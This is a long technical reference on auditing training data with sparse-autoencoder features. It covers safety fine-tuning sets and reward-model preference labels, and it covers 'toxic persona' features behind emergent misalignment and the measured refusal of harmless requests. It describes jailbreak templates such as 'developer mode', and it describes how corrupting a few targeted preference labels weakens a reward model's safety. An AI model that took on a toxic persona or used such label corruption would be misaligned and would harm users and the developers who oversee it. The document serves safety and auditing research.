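Finding the features takes few labelled examples. With 10% of the selection data, or about 200 toxic texts per language instead of 2,000, the classifier kept about 99% of its average performance across the 13 languages. An auditor working in a language far from English can therefore label a couple of hundred texts and select features again.

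### Filling gaps in safety training data

The same firing record can show what a safety training set lacks. Developers fine-tune models on examples of requests to refuse and requests to answer, but these examples seldom include rare kinds of harm. The Qwen Team looked for such gaps in WildJailbreak, a public collection of harmful and harmless requests, some plain and some written in the style of a jailbreak. Using a dictionary for Qwen3-8B, they largely followed the method of *Less is Enough*, targeting safety-relevant features that never fired on a sample of WildJailbreak. For each target, GPT-4 wrote a plain request and then rewrote it in several jailbreak styles. The team kept only requests that activated the target feature, and paired each with a refusal if it was harmful or a helpful answer if it was not.

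The resulting examples activated 99.74% of the target features, far more than the same number of examples drawn from WildJailbreak or generated without targets. This high coverage was close to guaranteed, because the method discards examples that don't activate their target feature. A better test is how a model behaves after training on the data. All the models in the table were also trained on 50,000 general instructions.

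| Safety examples added | Harmful requests that succeeded | Harmless requests refused | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | 3.5% | 61.75% |
| 8,000 from WildJailbreak | 22.0% | 34.5% | 71.75% |
| 4,000 from WildJailbreak, 4,000 generated without targets | 20.0% | 36.0% | 72.00% |
| 4,000 from WildJailbreak, 4,000 for missing features | 24.0% | 20.5% | 77.75% |
| 120,000 from WildJailbreak | 21.0% | 21.5% | 78.75% |

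The 8,000 targeted examples did nearly as well as 120,000. But accuracy here averages the two kinds of error, and the whole gain came from refusing fewer harmless requests, while slightly more harmful requests succeeded than with the other two sets of 8,000. All the error rates are multiples of half a percentage point, which suggests about 200 test prompts of each kind. If so, the rise in successful harmful requests from 20% to 24% is about one standard error and may be chance, while the fall in refusals of harmless requests from 36% to 20.5% is about 3.5 standard errors.

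The team's stated aim was to improve refusals of rare kinds of harm. In the experiment, filling the gaps instead taught the model when not to refuse. That is useful, but developers shouldn't assume it makes the model harder to misuse.

### A small safety dataset

Li, Yu and colleagues used features to choose from existing data. Half of the 2,400 examples in their dataset, Less is Safer, are harmful requests from TRIDENT-Edge with safe responses. They were chosen one at a time, each to add as many new safety features per word as possible. Counting per word keeps the selection from favoring long jailbreak prompts over short requests. The other half are harmless requests that look harmful, such as how to hide scratches from a broken bracelet so that nobody suspects self-harm. To make these, one model rewrote seed prompts until a safety classifier flagged them and another model still judged them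 harmless.

The researchers fine-tuned a Llama 3.1 8B model and Qwen3.5-9B on this dataset and on much larger ones. The table shows the average share of harmful requests that each model handled safely and the average share of harmless requests that it answered.

| Training data | Harmful handled safely, Llama | Harmful handled safely, Qwen | Harmless answered, Llama | Harmless answered, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
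| Less is Safer (2,400) | 95.6% | 90.3% | 72.3% | 84.1% |
| TRIDENT-Edge (19,000) | 98.0% | 97.3% | 50.8% | 59.7% |
| WildJailbreak (262,000) | 89.3% | 89.9% | 71.5% | 71.5% |

The small dataset gave the best balance between safety and answering harmless requests, but TRIDENT-Edge gave the safest models. On one set of jailbreaks, Qwen gave unsafe answers 26.2% of the time after training on the Less is Safer dataset and 8.8% after training on TRIDENT-Edge. Much of the difference comes from examples of harmless requests that look harmful, which TRIDENT-Edge lacks. Llama trained only on harmful requests, chosen with the same features, handled 97.9% of harmful requests safely but answered only 43.5% of harmless ones.

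A fairer test of the features used 1,200 harmful requests from another part of TRIDENT, selected in five ways. Feature-based selection gave the lowest unsafe rate on five of six measures. On one set of jailbreaks, the rate was 10.0%, compared with 19.7% for random selection and 17.8% for clustering by text embeddings. This is reasonable evidence that covering more safety features produces a more varied training set.

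Replacing the contrast list with the shorter label list left safety almost unchanged, but the share of harmless requests that the Llama model answered fell from 72.3% to 60.9%. The researchers think labels are a poor guide to harmless requests that look dangerous. The broad contrast list can therefore be better for choosing training data, even though it is a bad list of what to flag in an audit.

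### A dictionary adapted to safety text

General dictionaries learn mostly from ordinary text, so Li, Yu and colleagues continued training theirs on an equal mix of general text and safety text from 51 public sources. The dictionary then explained 84% of the variance in activations on held-out safety text, up from 73%, while the figure for general text stayed at about 76%.

The same contrast on TRIDENT-Edge gave 58,729 safety features with the adapted dictionary and 54,390 with the general one. Since the rule accepts so many unrelated features, the 8% increase is weak evidence that the adapted dictionary covers more dangers. The labels of the newly listed features are more informative. Some of these features are labelled as money laundering, stalking and illegal online marketplaces, and others respond to common jailbreak templates, such as telling the model it is in "developer mode". Some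 may be old features under new numbers, because the extra training moved the features' directions.

Rebuilding the 2,400-example dataset with the adapted dictionary had mixed effects. Qwen's unsafe rate on the jailbreaks mentioned above fell from 26.2% to 18.5%, and its overall balance improved slightly. Llama became a little safer on average but refused more harmless requests, and its balance got worse. The adaptation text also included prompts from the safety benchmarks, so the jailbreak result may overstate the improvement.

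The general dictionary was good enough for building training data, but the extra training could be worthwhile for auditing user prompts because it yields features that recognise jailbreak templates.

### Features behind a reward model's judgments

Preference data can be dangerous because of which answers the annotators chose. For example, LMArena voters vote against refusals, as the section on skewed representation described. In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) looked for the features behind such judgments inside reward models. They trained reward models from Llama 3.2 1B and 3B on about 102,000 safety-related pairs of answers, then trained a dictionary of 16,384 features on the reward models' activations. The last stage of the dictionary's training used only the final token of each sentence in the preference data, because that token tends to hold information about the whole sentence.

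Let $h_i^+$ be feature $i$'s total activation over the preferred answers and $h_i^-$ its total over the rejected ones. The contrast score is

$$s_i = \frac{h_i^+ - h_i^-}{h_i^+ + h_i^- + C},$$

where $C$ is the average of $h^+ + h^-$ over all features and keeps rarely active features from getting extreme scores. With totals of 80 and 20 and $C = 100$, the score is 0.3. GPT-4o then rated the features with the largest scores, positive or negative, for relevance to safety from 1 to 5, and the researchers kept the 32 that got a 5. This combines selection by contrast with a reading of what each feature responds to. On 500 random features, GPT-4o gave the same rating as human annotators more than 80% of the time.

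The top feature's label could be misleading. GPT-4o described the feature as capturing content that engages in or promotes harmful, explicit or discriminatory material, but its score was +0.59, which means it was more active in the preferred answers. Perhaps it responds to answers that name the harm in order to object to it. An auditor who counted it as a sign of harmful answers would get the direction of the association wrong.

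Shi and colleagues next scored each pair. For each answer, they subtracted the unsafe features' activity per token from the safe features' activity per token, and the pair's score was how much higher the result was for the preferred answer than for the rejected one. To test whether the score finds the pairs that matter, they swapped the preferred and rejected answers in the highest-scoring pairs and trained new reward models. They also tried removing the lowest-scoring pairs. The table shows the 1B model's results on RewardBench, a test of whether a reward model prefers the better of two answers.

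| Change to the preference data | Safety score | Chat score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3 | 89.4 |
| Swap a random 5% | 92.8 | 84.1 |
| Swap 5%, chosen by the reward model's own scores | 77.7 | 57.5 |
| Swap 5%, chosen by safety features | 71.8 | 91.3 |
| Swap 0.5%, chosen by safety features | 83.1 | 89.1 |
| Remove a random 4% | 93.0 | 91.1 |
| Remove 4%, chosen by safety features | 94.2 | 90.8 |

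Swapping the labels on about 500 pairs chosen by the features lowered the safety score by nine points and left the chat score almost unchanged. Swapping ten times as many at random did not reduce safety. The number of wrong labels in a dataset is therefore a poor guide to the damage they do, and a reviewer with limited time should start with the pairs that the features rank highest. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could use the same ranking to choose which labels to corrupt.

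The evidence that features can find bad pairs is weaker. Removing the lowest-scoring 4% raised the safety score by 1.9 points for the 1B model and 1.6 for the 3B model, but removing random pairs gave the 1B model scores from 91.2 to 93.0.

Specialised training of the dictionary mattered here too. Swapping 0.5% of the pairs lowered the safety score to 83.1 with the specialised dictionary, but to 91.1 with one trained only on general text.

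A similar approach can suggest where a chatbot fails to refuse harmful requests. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr, 2026) predicts how likely Llama 3.2 3B Instruct is to begin its answer with "I can't" from 75 features whose average strength differed between harmful and harmless prompts. The model refused only about 63% of harmful prompts. Features for requests to stereotype religious and ethnic groups lowered the predicted chance of refusal, which suggests a gap in the model's safety training.

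The prediction was poor, though. It was right for 69.6% of a mixed set of harmful and harmless prompts, while always guessing the more common outcome would have been right for 68.0%. One of the features fired both on requests for Holocaust denial and on requests to pull subject lines out of corporate emails, so its effect on the prediction may come mostly from the emails. An auditor would confirm a gap by sending the model requests for stereotypes and reading what it writes.

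### Persona features and narrow fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a model on bad examples of a narrow task can make it behave harmfully in unrelated areas, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Testing the model only on the narrow task would miss this.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, an OpenAI study that first appeared in 2025, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause of emergent misalignment by comparing feature activations before and after fine-tuning. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, describe the first step as selecting the features whose activations differ most between the two models. The researchers then steered models with these features to see which ones change behaviour. Steering is necessary because a change in activation may be only a side effect of fine-tuning.

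The feature that pushed the original model most strongly towards misalignment was clearly interpretable as a "toxic persona", according to *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. In the pretraining data, it fired most strongly on quotes from morally questionable characters. Among jailbreak prompts, it responded most to those that try to change which character the model plays. OpenAI reports finding the feature in GPT-4o.

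Features that weaken after fine-tuning also matter, and an auditor who lists only those that strengthen would miss them. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* describes the feature whose activation fell most in misaligned models compared with control models. This feature seems to be part of the model's usual helpful character. Strengthening it reduced the misaligned models' misalignment score to below 1%, a larger reduction than any other feature produced.

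The pattern also appears outside OpenAI's models. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) made the same comparison on four open-weight models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. Fine-tuning on misaligned data strengthened features for jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened features for safety and the assistant's identity. Steering single features made aligned models misaligned in up to 62% of cases and brought misaligned models almost back to normal.

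These features might warn a developer about bad training data. Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona feature can predict whether a model will show emergent misalignment. This test requires a fine-tuned model, so the developer could, for example, fine-tune a copy on the suspect data, give the original and the copy the same prompts, and check whether the feature is more active in the copy. Fixing the problem may also take little data, since fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples was enough to restore alignment.

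Counting how often the feature activates on the training data would probably be less reliable than comparing the models. A file of wrong medical advice written in a calm, professional tone may contain nothing that resembles a villain's speech, even if training on it made the model behave like a villain. The model comparison could also miss other kinds of misalignment that work through different features, because the researchers identified this feature in models they already knew to be misaligned.

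Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents from an open pretraining collection for the origins of the features that controlled misalignment, and retrieved recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agency. A developer can read these documents, but villains are a normal part of fiction, and finding such stories doesn't establish that removing them would prevent misalignment. To test that, a developer would have to train models with and without the stories.

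Only the developer of a closed model can make such comparisons, as Anthropic did with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A later section describes an exercise in which teams searched a model for an objective its trainers had hidden.

### When no safety feature fires

When a safety feature fires on a document, a reviewer can read the document and see whether it contains instructions for a weapon or a news report about one. If no safety feature fires anywhere in a dataset, the reviewer has no flagged documents to check and can't tell whether the dataset is clean or the features missed dangerous content.

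The size of the dataset doesn't settle this, because misses tend to cluster. If a feature caught 60% of dangerous documents and missed the rest at random, it would have about a one in 90 million chance of missing all of 20 such documents. But if the 20 are all in Amharic, or all use the same unfamiliar jailbreak template, the feature could miss every one for the same reason.

An auditor can test whether features miss harmful content by planting a few dozen harmful documents, in the languages and formats that the dataset uses, before the count and checking that the features fire on them. If the features fire on these documents but not on the rest of the data, that is some evidence that the rest contains few documents like the planted ones. It is not evidence about kinds of harmful content that weren't planted, so the auditor should publish the list of planted examples and shouldn't call the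 dataset safe.

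## How features miss concepts, mislabel them and change between training runs

Planting harmful documents shows whether a feature misses them. To correct a count for the misses, an auditor needs the feature's sensitivity, which is how often it fires on inputs that contain its concept (called recall in classifier tests). Sensitivity can't be measured from the passages people read to label a feature, because the feature fires on all of them.

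### Features that stay silent on similar texts

Measuring sensitivity directly requires a text collection with every occurrence of the concept marked, and few such collections exist. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, had a language model write test texts instead. For each feature, they collected 15 short passages on which it fires, including the ten on which it fires most strongly, and asked GPT-4.1-mini for ten new texts that share what the passages have in common. If the passages all mention watermelons, the model writes more sentences about watermelons, and a feature that fires on seven of the ten scores 0.7. They left the feature's label out of the prompt because including it in early trials had made the new texts less likely to activate the feature. Some labels were probably too general.

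Most features in a dictionary of about a million for Gemma 2 2B scored well. But of the 1,347 tested features whose labels scored at least 0.9, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new texts, including 23 that fired on a fifth or fewer. An auditor who chose features by label score would pick a poor detector about 6% of the time. Sensitivity had almost no correlation with how often a feature fires (−0.06) and only a weak one with the label score (0.24), so neither can replace testing sensitivity directly.

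A low score could also mean that GPT-4.1-mini wrote bad test texts. To check, Tian and colleagues mixed 62 texts that had failed to activate their feature with real passages and unrelated ones, and had people judge them all blind. The judges rated 79% of the failed texts indistinguishable from the feature's own passages, against 83% of the real passages, so most of the misses were failures of the features rather than the result of bad texts.

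Average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 for dictionaries with 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 for those with a million. Sensitivity also fell with size in seven smaller families of autoencoders. This complicates the advice to use the largest dictionary when looking for missing concepts, because a larger dictionary has features for more concepts but each feature catches somewhat fewer of its cases on average.

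The averages probably overstate how reliable the features would be in an audit. Tian and colleagues dropped features that fired fewer than 15 times in two million tokens, and features that often stopped firing when the passage was cut to about 20 tokens. These filters removed 79% of the features in the million-feature dictionaries, including the rare ones needed for a safety audit. The test texts also imitate passages on which the feature already fires, so a feature that responds only to harmful requests about drugs could score 1.0 and still miss every harmful request about weapons.

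### Competition for a fixed number of places

A top-K autoencoder can also miss a concept because it keeps only the K highest-scoring features. Suppose K is 3 and a sentence about an asylum court case gives a law feature a score of 9, a date feature 7, a city feature 4.1 and an asylum feature 4.0. The asylum feature is set to zero, though a small change of wording could lift it above the city feature.

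Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured this with paraphrases in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*. They checked how many of the features active on a text were still active on a paraphrase of it. They trained dictionaries of three sizes on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, with three settings for the active-feature budget K. The table shows the results for rare features, which they define as firing on 0.5% to 5% of inputs.

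| Active-feature budget | Sensitivity of rare features | Texts with a nearly tied cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.645 | 10% |
| 64 | 0.591 | 27% |
| 128 | 0.497 | 54% |

A cutoff is nearly tied when the lowest-scoring feature kept scores less than 0.01 above the highest-scoring feature dropped. Varying the dictionary size from 3,072 to 12,288 features changed sensitivity by less than two points. Reconstruction improved as the budget grew, so a developer who chose a setting by reconstruction alone would get the least dependable rare features.

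Features closest to the cutoff disappeared in 94.1% of cases, compared with 0.6% for those farthest from it. In one example, a rare feature ranked last of the 128 kept and fell to 155th after a paraphrase that preserved the sentence's content. A feature can also stay in the top 128 and still become inactive, because ReLU sets negative scores to zero.

These rates may not apply to an ordinary audit. Huang and colleagues averaged the activations of all the tokens in a short text and encoded the average, although the dictionary had learned to reconstruct single tokens. An auditor who encodes each token and then pools the results gives a feature many chances to fire. Sensitivity also varied a lot between models, and was 0.929 for rare features in a dictionary with a budget of 128 for a small Qwen model.

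Tian and colleagues found the opposite effect, with slightly higher average sensitivity in dictionaries that have a larger budget of active features per token. Both results can be right because the studies tested different firings. Tian and colleagues built their test texts mainly from strong firings and excluded the rarest features, and a larger budget leaves more room for a concept that is clearly present. Huang and colleagues started from every firing, including the marginal ones that a larger budget admits, which are the easiest to lose. The extra firings that *Qwen-Scope* gets from using 100 active features instead of 50 are therefore likely to depend on the wording.

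A false finding that material was removed is most likely when an auditor follows individual documents. Suppose a developer has a language model rewrite a medical dataset, and a feature for kidney disease that fired on 200 of the originals fires on only 100 of their rewrites. The auditor could conclude that rewriting removed half of the kidney disease material, even though the feature may also fire on 100 rewrites whose originals it missed, which the paraphrase test doesn't count. The feature's frequency over the whole dataset could be unchanged, so it is the safer figure to report.

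Huang and colleagues also tried a repair, adding a training term to keep a feature that is active on the original text ranked above its closest competitors on the paraphrase. On new texts, this raised the sensitivity of rare features in the GPT-2 dictionary from 0.467 to 0.555, with almost no loss in reconstruction. The Qwen figure rose only from 0.929 to 0.946, and the Gemma 2 9B figure fell slightly, from 0.647 to 0.639. The unrepaired GPT-2 dictionary scored 0.585 on the smaller set of paraphrases used to design the repair, so the choice of test texts affected the score about as much as the repair did.

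### General features that specific ones replace

Some misses are systematic, and more careful wording won't fix them. In feature absorption, a general feature doesn't fire on some cases because a more specific feature fires instead. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) described this in features for the first letter of a word. *SAEBench* (2025) gives the example of a feature for words starting with S that fires on 95% of them and misses a seemingly arbitrary 5%.

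The cause is the pressure to use few features. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) illustrates this with India and Asia. Suppose the activations on the word "India" are the sum of two directions at right angles, each of length 1, one for Asia and one for what is particular to India. Two separate features rebuild the sum with values of 1 and 1, which add 2 to the sparsity penalty. A single India feature that points halfway between the two directions rebuilds it equally well with a value of √2, which adds only about 1.41. Because India is always in Asia, combining the two directions never causes an error, and training favours the combined feature. The Asia feature then has nothing left to rebuild on this word, so it does not activate.

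Researchers measure absorption with first letters because the correct answer is known from a word's spelling. They train a simple classifier to read the first letter from the activations and find the features that track each letter. Then they look for words on which the classifier is right but those features do not fire. If another feature fires on the word and points in roughly the classifier's direction, it has absorbed the case. The 2024 version of this test deleted features to see which one mattered. *SAEBench* instead measures how much each feature contributes along the classifier's direction, which works at every layer. It also detects partial absorption, where the general feature still fires but more weakly.

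In feature splitting, unlike absorption, the general feature disappears altogether. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a punctuation feature that splits into features for commas, periods and question marks. An auditor who looks for a punctuation feature after a split finds none and knows that something is missing. After absorption, the auditor still finds one with a sensible label and good examples, so it is harder to notice that the feature undercounts.

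A second dictionary can help estimate how much of a general feature a specific one has absorbed. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, analyse an idealised case in which one dictionary keeps the general feature intact and the other switches it off wherever the specific feature fires. Matching the two on the same texts recovers the absorbed share of the general feature's energy (the sum of its squared activations), which can differ from the share of documents that a count would miss. If the general feature has a value of 2 on 30 documents that the specific one takes over, and 1 on 70 others, the absorbed share is 120/190, or 63%, but a count misses only 30% of the documents. In a full dictionary, many other features compete for the same matches, so the estimate is less exact.

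Changes to training can reduce absorption. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) disrupts the co-occurrence patterns in the training text and reports consistently less absorption in dictionaries for Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B. Matryoshka autoencoders nest small dictionaries inside larger ones, and the small ones must rebuild the activations on their own, which protects general features. Tian and colleagues found that the sensitivity of Matryoshka autoencoders also falls as they grow.

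With a published dictionary, the simplest remedy is to count a group of features together. For Asia, the auditor would search the labels for Asian countries and cities, then count a document if any of those features or the general Asia feature fires. Each extra feature also adds false alarms.

### A gap between two groups that does not exist

In a bias audit, absorption is most harmful when it affects one group more than another. Suppose an auditor has 10,000 comments about each of two religious groups, and 2.5% of the comments about each group are insults. A feature for religious insults catches 60% of those aimed at the first group. Several well-known slurs against the second group have their own features, which have absorbed many of the cases, so the general feature catches only 30%. In both sets, the general feature fires on 0.5% of the harmless comments.

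For the first group, the feature fires on 150 of the 250 insults and about 49 harmless comments, an observed rate of 2.0%. For the second, it fires on 75 insults and again about 49 harmless comments, a rate of 1.2%. The auditor would report that the first group receives about 60% more insults, although the true rates are equal. The difference is more than four standard errors, so a significance test would support the false conclusion, and a larger sample would make that conclusion look more certain.

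If $p$ is the true rate, $s$ the sensitivity and $f$ the false firing rate, the observed rate $o$ is

$$o = p\,s + (1-p)\,f,$$

and solving for $p$ gives the correction:

$$p = \frac{o - f}{s - f}$$

For the first group this is (1.99 − 0.5)/(60 − 0.5), and for the second (1.24 − 0.5)/(30 − 0.5), with all figures in percent. Both come to 2.5%. Epidemiologists use the same correction for diagnostic tests that miss some patients and wrongly flag some healthy people.

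The accuracy of the corrected rate depends on the estimates of sensitivity and false firing rate used to calculate it. If the auditor estimates the second group's sensitivity from 50 insults and the feature fires on 15, the 95% interval for the sensitivity is about 17% to 43%, so the corrected rate could be between 1.7% and 4.4%. With 500 insults, that range shrinks to 2.2% to 2.9%. The false firing rate matters just as much when a concept is rare. If it were 1% for the second group and the auditor assumed 0.5%, the corrected rate would be 2.5% when the true rate was 0.8%.

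The auditor has to measure both rates separately for each group, on comments chosen without using the feature. Choosing only comments on which it fires would make its sensitivity look perfect. If 2.5% of comments are insults, finding 500 insults by random sampling means annotating about 20,000 comments, and those annotations would give the insult rate directly. The correction is therefore most useful when a similar labelled collection already exists, or when the auditor wants to apply one set of measurements to many similar datasets.

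### Labels that fit only the strongest firings

A feature can fire reliably and still mislead if its label is wrong. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, had a language model label every feature in two dictionaries of 32,768 features each for the small model Pythia-160M. A scoring model tested each label on 200 passages, half of which made the feature fire. The average score was 0.72, while guessing would score about 0.5. A quarter of the labels scored below 0.62, and only a quarter above 0.8.

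An automated score can also be too low. Tian and colleagues looked at features with high sensitivity and low label scores, and most seemed interpretable to a human reader. A low score is a reason to read the feature's examples before discarding it.

One example in the benchmark study by Bohacek and colleagues shows how a label can mislead without such a reading. A feature labelled "Image contrast adjustments in photo editing and computer vision" had one of the lowest scores for Llama 3.1 8B. When the researchers looked at the data, they found that the feature responds to image-editing metadata, Photoshop scripts and tutorials. The label alone would suggest that the model is bad at editing photographs, though it handles only text.

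A label written from a feature's strongest activations, as in that study, can inflate a count considerably. Suppose a feature fires on 1,000 documents and its strongest examples are all court rulings on asylum, so it is labeled "asylum rulings". As the activation weakens, the documents mention visas, then passports, then airports. The auditor sorts the 1,000 documents by activation value into five bands of 200, reads 20 from each, and finds that the label fits 95%, 70%, 40%, 20% and 10% of them. The average is 47%, so only about 470 of the 1,000 documents are about asylum rulings.

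Comparing with a reference dataset doesn't remove this error. If the feature fires on 5% of the documents in each of two collections, but strongly in one and weakly in the other, the frequencies match and the auditor reports no difference, even if one collection contains asylum rulings and the other travel advice. Jiang and colleagues partly avoid the problem by using random examples and a judge model.

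### Different features from the same data

Even with perfect labels, a second training run would produce a different list of features. Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of dictionaries on the same model and data, in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They paired up the features of the two runs to maximize the total similarity of their directions. They counted a feature as shared if pairing by encoder direction and by decoder direction both gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means identical directions.

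Training runs shared 30% of their features in dictionaries of about 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B, and 42% in dictionaries of 32,768 features for Pythia-160M. Adding runs slowly raised the share of features with a match, but with nine runs, about 35% of the features in any one run still had no counterpart in the other eight. Runs shared fewer features when the dictionary or the active-feature budget was larger, and more when training was longer. Paulo and Belrose doubt that absorption is the main cause of the differences, partly because longer training makes absorption worse even though it increases sharing. Autoencoders with an L1 penalty, the kind described at the start of this reference, were more stable between runs than top-K ones.

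Unmatched features can still be meaningful. One run had a feature for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, with a label score of 0.865. Its assigned partner in the other run responded to single characters inside longer words, and the two had a similarity of 0.10. If two auditors had each used one of these dictionaries on the same legal texts, only one would have had a count of such citations.

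Rerunning an audit with the same published dictionary gives the same answer every time, so it doesn't test whether the result depends on the training run. An auditor can test that by training a second dictionary or using one that someone else trained.

Paulo and Belrose compared feature directions, but an audit depends on which inputs make features fire. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that the two can disagree completely, even when two dictionaries reconstruct the activations perfectly. A pair of features can point in the same direction and never fire together, or fire on exactly the same inputs and point in unrelated directions. They also analyze how one feature can split into several with the same direction. If it splits into four equal parts, each part has a similarity of 1 to the original by direction and 0.5 by firing. The 30% figure is therefore a warning about feature lists, but it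 doesn't mean that 70% of an audit's frequencies would change.

### Massive activations

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, traced part of the instability to extremely large activations that language models produce on a few tokens, often the first in a text. These activations point in nearly the same direction each time. In the middle layers of the ten models they studied, a single direction accounted for 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the activations.

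Top-K training allows many ways of rebuilding that direction. Suppose the activation on a token is 10 along it. One feature pointing exactly that way rebuilds it with a value of 10. Two features, each with a value of about 8.3, also work if each points 0.6 along the direction and 0.8 sideways, with the sideways parts opposed so that they cancel. Both solutions are exact and stay within the limit of K active features. An L1 penalty would favour the single feature, because its value of 10 is less than the pair's total of 16.7, but top-K training has no such penalty. The activations have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so the next run can produce a pair whose sideways parts are perpendicular to those of the first. A feature from one pair would then have a similarity of only 0.36 to its equivalent in the other.

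Deleting one feature of the pair leaves the other's sideways part uncancelled, which makes the model's predictions much worse. Researchers often rank features by how much deleting them harms predictions, so the arbitrary features rank near the top. In five of the models, only 5% to 11% of the 50 most important features recurred in another run, compared with 47% to 63% of all features.

In the models with the problem, subtracting the dominant direction before training the autoencoder and adding it back to the output raised sharing among the top 50 features from between 4% and 39.5% to between 73% and 99.5%. Sharing across the whole dictionary stayed between 44% and 68%. Massive activations therefore explain why the most important features failed to recur, but most of the mismatch that Paulo and Belrose measured has some other cause.

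Auditors can get most of the benefit without retraining. Leaving out the 1% to 4% of live features that point even slightly along the dominant direction raised sharing among the top 50 features to between 77.5% and 96%. Only about 1% of live features cause the problem, so a ranking by firing frequency should suffer less than one by importance. A ranking by mean strength is more exposed, since these features have very large values. Dropping the first token from the pooling solves the problem for Llama 3.1 8B, where the dominant direction's share of the variance falls from 97% to 3%, but not for Qwen 2.5 7B, where it stays at 99.7%.

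Labels for the top features improved too. For Pythia-1.4B, the label score (an AUC, where 0.5 is chance) rose from 0.551 to 0.732 when a Qwen model wrote the labels and a Mistral model scored them. With the roles reversed, it rose from 0.669 to 0.743. The same unrepaired features scored 0.551 or 0.669 depending on which model wrote the labels and which scored them, which is a reason to distrust small differences between label scores.

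Massive activations also inflate the share of variance that a dictionary explains. Delisle and Tan's dictionaries for Qwen 2.5 7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. The variance outside that direction matters more to an audit because it carries most of what distinguishes one text from another. Similarly, an ordinary dictionary for DINOv2, the vision model used in the comparison of image generators, left 1.3% of the total variance unexplained but 34% of the variance outside the dominant direction. An auditor choosing a dictionary should ask for the figure that excludes the dominant direction or check how the dictionary's makers handled extreme values.

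### Stable results from unstable features

Bohacek and colleagues knew of the evidence on instability and tested whether their benchmark results were stable. Their first test was the 100 reruns that each left out a random 20% of the questions. The coverage scores varied about as little as the model scores (a standard deviation of 0.025). Every rerun used the same dictionary, so this tests the choice of questions but not the choice of features. It is also a mild test of the questions, because leaving out a random fifth of the data moves an average only half as much as drawing a fresh sample of the original size would.

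The second test compared the results with those from the Gemma 2 2B dictionary, which has about a third as many features. Llama's weak points included "Explaining time requirements and duration", and the nearest Gemma feature was "Dates and numeric sequences". Among the strengths, a Llama feature for legal argument in multiple-choice questions corresponded to a Gemma feature for legal cases and procedure. The researchers claim agreement only on themes, not on individual features. Their evidence is a set of examples, and anyone looking for matches between two long lists will find some by chance.

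Two dictionaries can find the same themes with different features, because they can divide the same texts in different ways. Suppose 100 questions in a benchmark involve time. One dictionary has a feature for historical dates that fires on 60 of them and one for durations that fires on the other 40. A second dictionary divides them by format, with a feature for times written in digits that fires on 50 questions and one for times written in words that fires on the other 50. If each format feature fires on half of the date questions and half of the duration questions, neither closely matches a feature in the first dictionary (the highest similarity by firing is 0.55). But in both dictionaries, the time features together cover the same 100 questions, so a model that struggles with time will score badly on them either way.

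Delisle and Tan cite a similar result from Gerasimov and colleagues (2026) for activations. Individual features often don't recur from one run to the next, but the subspaces that groups of features span mostly do. The features that do recur carry most of the information that matters for reconstruction and prediction.

A finding about a broad theme is therefore much more reliable than one about a single feature, and adding up related features before comparing datasets makes it more reliable still. This helps less with rare concepts, because a dictionary may have dozens of features related to time but only one for nerve agents, or none. In Paulo and Belrose's runs, the features that fired least often were the ones that no other run shared. Two dictionaries can also agree because both lack the same rare concept. For a finding that depends on one rare feature, the auditor should rerun the count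 with a dictionary from a different training run. If that dictionary has no comparable feature, the auditor should treat the finding as a lead to check in the text.

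## Checking a finding and comparing it with simpler methods

A finding that recurs in a second dictionary can still have the wrong label, and checking the label takes much less work than checking for recurrence. Auditors should therefore start with the quick checks and run the slower ones only on findings that pass the earlier ones. The table lists five checks, roughly in order of the work they take.

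| Check | What the auditor can claim if the finding passes |
|---|---|
| Read texts on which the feature fires and texts on which it is silent | The feature responds to roughly what its label describes |
| Count the concept without using the feature | The concept is more or less common here than in the reference dataset |
| Plant known cases | The audit would probably have noticed similar material |
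| Repeat with a second dictionary | The result doesn't depend on one dictionary |
| Test a model trained on the data | The pattern in the data changes what a model does |

Few findings need all five checks. Checking a claim about frequency can stop after the independent count, but a claim that something is absent also needs planted cases, and a claim about a model's behaviour needs an experiment on a model.

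### Reading what fires and what stays silent

Suppose a feature labelled "tenants' rights" fires in 4% of the documents in one collection of legal advice and 0.5% in another. The auditor reads about 20 documents where it fires, chosen from the whole range of activation values, then uses a keyword search to find documents about renting where it does not fire. In the first collection, the feature fires on "landlord" and "security deposit". In the second, many of the documents where it does not fire describe the same disputes in British terms, such as "letting agent" and "tenancy", so the feature may be responding to American wording.

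A feature can miss a whole language in the same way. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, describe a feature that detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English sentences (AUC 0.99) but much less well in French versions of them (AUC 0.64). They translated the phrase into 15 languages, and the feature responded most strongly to English and not at all to French.

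Reading examples also exposes wrong labels. Another feature in the same study picked out Italian places with an AUC of 0.989, but its automatic label was "names of researchers and scientific authors". An auditor who searched the labels for Italy would have missed the feature.

It helps to write a feature's new label using the data being audited. When Jiang and colleagues rewrote all their labels using web text and chat data, feature-based search got better on datasets that resembled those sources.

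### Counting the concept independently

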